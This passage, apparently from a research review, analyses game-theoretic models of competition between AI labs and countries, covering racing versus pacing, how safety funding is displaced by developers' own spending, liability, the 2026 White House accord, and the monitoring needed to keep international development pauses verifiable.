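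The two most important strategies are racing and pacing. A firm that races always develops at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other advance together along the threshold, without risk, and a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. If the hazard is constant beyond the threshold, the outcomes are as follows.

| Hazard rate | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only |
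| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get if both race. If the hazard is below this limit, each firm prefers that both race. The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above this limit, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

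Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits are then 5 and 10 percent a year. At a hazard of 6 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. The threat of a race can also keep both firms at the safe speed, since each knows that speeding up would start one.

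That threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. In an extension, rivals see a firm's new capability only when the firm deploys a model, after a fixed lag. If firms also discount future profits at 30 percent a year, then by the paper's formula, pacing is possible at a hazard of 6 percent only if the lag is at most about 10.5 months. At a hazard of 9 percent, the lag can be as long as about six years.

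This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, teams make one choice and use information only to judge how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to punish a rival that breaks away. Whether disclosure helps may therefore depend on whether developers have time to respond to what they learn.

The conclusions depend on there being a threshold that everyone can see and along which development is completely safe. Even when only pacing is sustainable, a leader already far beyond the threshold may profit more by continuing to race than by waiting for safety to catch up.

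### How much faster competing labs develop

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another of Gan's papers, estimates the size of the effect using the 18-month scenario from the single-developer model. Three labs each choose a constant share of computing power for capability research and spend 5 percent on safety. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. One lab will win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

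| Case | Share for capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two competing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
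| Four or five competing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the industry's cumulative hazard falls by at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the value of a head start and $\pi$ the prize's share of industry value. With three labs, this comes to 0.083. Under a common rule, the requirement is only *r*, or 0.0025. Two forces cause the difference. A lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and a head start takes winning chances away from its rivals, although the prize itself is no larger.

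Removing the contest before making each lab count all of the hazard it adds lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. In the reverse order, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap, because the contest and the uncounted hazard amplify each other. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and the average is 44 percent.

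These results do not predict how fast real labs will go, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that competing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. No value produces that share if development at full speed takes less than about 13 months or has less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule also serves the labs' joint profits and ignores harm to everyone else.

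The rows with more labs assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, labs may do less capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

In the model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about improving capability. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would take into account all the hazard it added. Real publication is delayed and incomplete, which restores some of the competition. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

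### What competition does to a funder's budget

When a funder pays for safety work, developers may cut their own. In the free-riding example, the two developers want 9.2 units of effort in total, regardless of who pays for it. If a foundation provides 5 units, the developers provide 4.2, and the exposure stays at 4 percent. The exposure falls only if the foundation provides more than 9.2 units.

Developers' own mitigation can change the best division of a budget. Suppose the exposures are again 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for pathogens and 1 percent for nuclear weapons. Suppose also that AI developers would reduce their risk to 4 percent without help, and that nobody else works on the other two risks. The table compares the static model's division with one that gives AI nothing. Each division lists the units for AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, in that order.

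| Budget | Static division | Total exposure left | Best division with nothing for AI | Total exposure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 7.7% | 0 / 10 / 0 | 6.1% |
| 15 | 13.5 / 1.5 / 0 | 6.2% | 0 / 13 / 2 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 16 / 4 / 0 | 5.0% | 0 / 15.5 / 4.5 | 5.3% |

AI is the largest risk throughout, but a funder with a budget below about 18 units does better by leaving AI safety to the developers. A funder with a larger budget should spend far more on it than the developers would have. A modest grant to AI safety is the worst choice, because it replaces the developers' spending without raising the total.

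Complete displacement is an extreme case that requires the developers to know about the grant and to regard the work it funds as equivalent to their own. Research that no developer would have paid for displaces much less.

A matching grant also avoids the problem. If the funder pays half the cost of every unit, each developer will fund units that reduce risk by half as much as it previously required, and the exposure falls to 2 percent. The funder's share is 8.0 units, which would achieve nothing as an unconditional grant. With a budget of 10, matching the AI developers and spending the rest on pathogens leaves a total exposure of 5.5 percent, lower than either 10-unit division in the table. In general, paying a share $1-1/n$ of the cost produces the effort that the *n* developers would have chosen together.

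In a race, however, developers can respond by going faster when safety takes fewer resources or works better. In Gan's model, competing labs do this when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If they kept capability research at 50 percent of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. They raise that share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Faster development cancels about 26 percent of the reduction in risk. With the larger productivity improvements that Gan tests, it cancels 29 to 34 percent.

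Forcing every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety has a similar effect. The labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. The model probably exaggerates the labs' move into capability research, since its labs lose nothing by turning customers away.

Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that the effect of safety research depends on what it improves. In the example with limits of 5 and 10 percent, if research lowers the hazard of developing beyond the threshold from 6 to 4 percent a year, the firms can no longer sustain pacing. A decade of racing carries a 33 percent chance of disaster, whereas pacing at the higher hazard would have carried none. But if research makes the threshold advance at 80 percent of top speed instead of half, the limits fall to 2 and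 4 percent, and pacing becomes the only sustainable outcome at a hazard of 6 percent.

### When one developer or country slows down

Models differ on how rivals react to one developer's restraint. In the free-riding model, as one developer pledges more effort, the other makes less, until the pledge exceeds 9.2 units. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, by contrast, that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and more safely, its competitors slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals can respond either way, depending on the size of the prize. In its baseline, when one lab cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

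Some experimental evidence suggests that people reciprocate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. If a leader held back, those behind might therefore feel less pressure to develop unsafely. But real developers may behave differently, because they answer to investors, employees and governments, and the participants in this simple game did not.

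When countries compete, restraint by the leader can raise total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that is six months behind, never slows down, and makes much of its progress by copying the leader. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe in either country under different policies for the leader.

| Leader's policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger in both | If both countries continue to the end |
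|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% | 97% |
| Fixed shares: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

Considering only the leader's development, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75 to 65 percent. But it slows the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stage, which lets the follower catch up while both have highly capable AI. Fixed shares do better partly because they spread the delay over the whole period. In the last column, the pause achieves little because the danger from the follower continues after the leader has finished.

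A funder can also affect how long the leader can wait. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader, for example through better security at AI companies, lengthens the longest possible pause from 12.0 to 15.2 months. The risk with the longest pause then falls from 29 to 18 percent, assuming the first country to finish ends the danger. Gan does not estimate what such security would cost.

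### How rivalry can encourage safety

Competition weakens safety when a catastrophe would harm everyone equally. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan finds that the risk of such a catastrophe does not slow a race between developers, but that private liability can make waiting worthwhile again if it is large enough.

Suppose the first of two developers to launch an AI system earns $10 billion, and a launch without further safety work has a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each developer $20 billion. Launching first is worth 10 − 4 = $6 billion, and letting the rival launch is worth −$4 billion. The advantage of going first is therefore $10 billion, regardless of the size of the shared loss. If whoever causes the disaster must pay a further $50 billion, the expected penalty is $10 billion, which cancels the advantage. A larger penalty makes waiting better.

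No one can be held liable after extinction, and a company cannot pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. Liability is therefore a better deterrent against disasters that the company would survive.

Customers can encourage safety work much as the matching grant does. If each unit of safety work in the free-riding example brought in revenue worth half its cost, the two developers would reduce the exposure to 2 percent, the same level as with the grant. But customers mostly reward safety they can observe, such as reliable answers, and may know little about the risk of losing control of a future model.

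Reputation may have contributed to a recent round of transparency commitments. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and that Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI. Matching a rival's transparency barely slows a company down. By contrast, leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that none of them could slow down alone.

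A government could also enter the race itself. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that a public AI project that puts safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious.

### The White House accord

If no developer will slow down alone, developers can try to reach an agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, form a team to check that its controls work, hire an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

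AI labs have agreed to hire model safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it neither limits speed nor imposes penalties, so each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. The accord could still make development safer if audits lead companies to do more or better safety research. In the model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent still leaves a 54 percent chance of catastrophe.

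The model does not include the audits, which might catch a dangerous system before its release. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that audits could also make pacing easier to sustain if they helped companies learn about one another's internal capabilities sooner. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn little from them.

### Agreements that countries can verify

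A binding agreement between countries would have to hold even when they are tempted to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader and a follower both stop capability research and continue safety research. Either can secretly resume capability research. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and they are racing again.

Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes: 2.5 to each country if both comply, 3.2 to a successful cheat, 1.0 to each in an open race and 0.6 to a country that keeps waiting while the other advances. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and costs each country 27*m*. The response window *w* is the number of months in which detection would still be useful. The countries can sustain the agreement if some level of monitoring satisfies

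$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0}\ \le\ m\ \le\ \frac{2.5-1.0}{27}.$$

The left side is the monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will accept before it prefers an open race. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader, so the agreement is possible. But computing power keeps growing while research is paused, which makes secret work faster. Twelve months into the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after 24 months it would take only 5.7. The catch-up time becomes too short for the agreement to remain possible at month 18.9, even though neither country has advanced.

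| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Response takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Spending money to make verification cheaper can therefore lower risk without solving any technical problem in AI safety. If the danger again ends when the first country finishes, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent. How much of this reduction a funder could achieve depends on the price of monitoring, for which Gan assumes a value.

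The agreement is fragile in other ways. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but about two out of three attempts would succeed. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the baseline monitoring cost. An open race also remains a stable outcome, so two countries that could both gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one.

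The dates depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes after the pause and still finishes development first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The leader's threat to resume research must also be credible. The values above assume a milder danger than Gan's main scenario, in which an open race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the main scenario's risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so the follower has no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

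Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any period in the table. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as computing power grows, or schedule an earlier restart.
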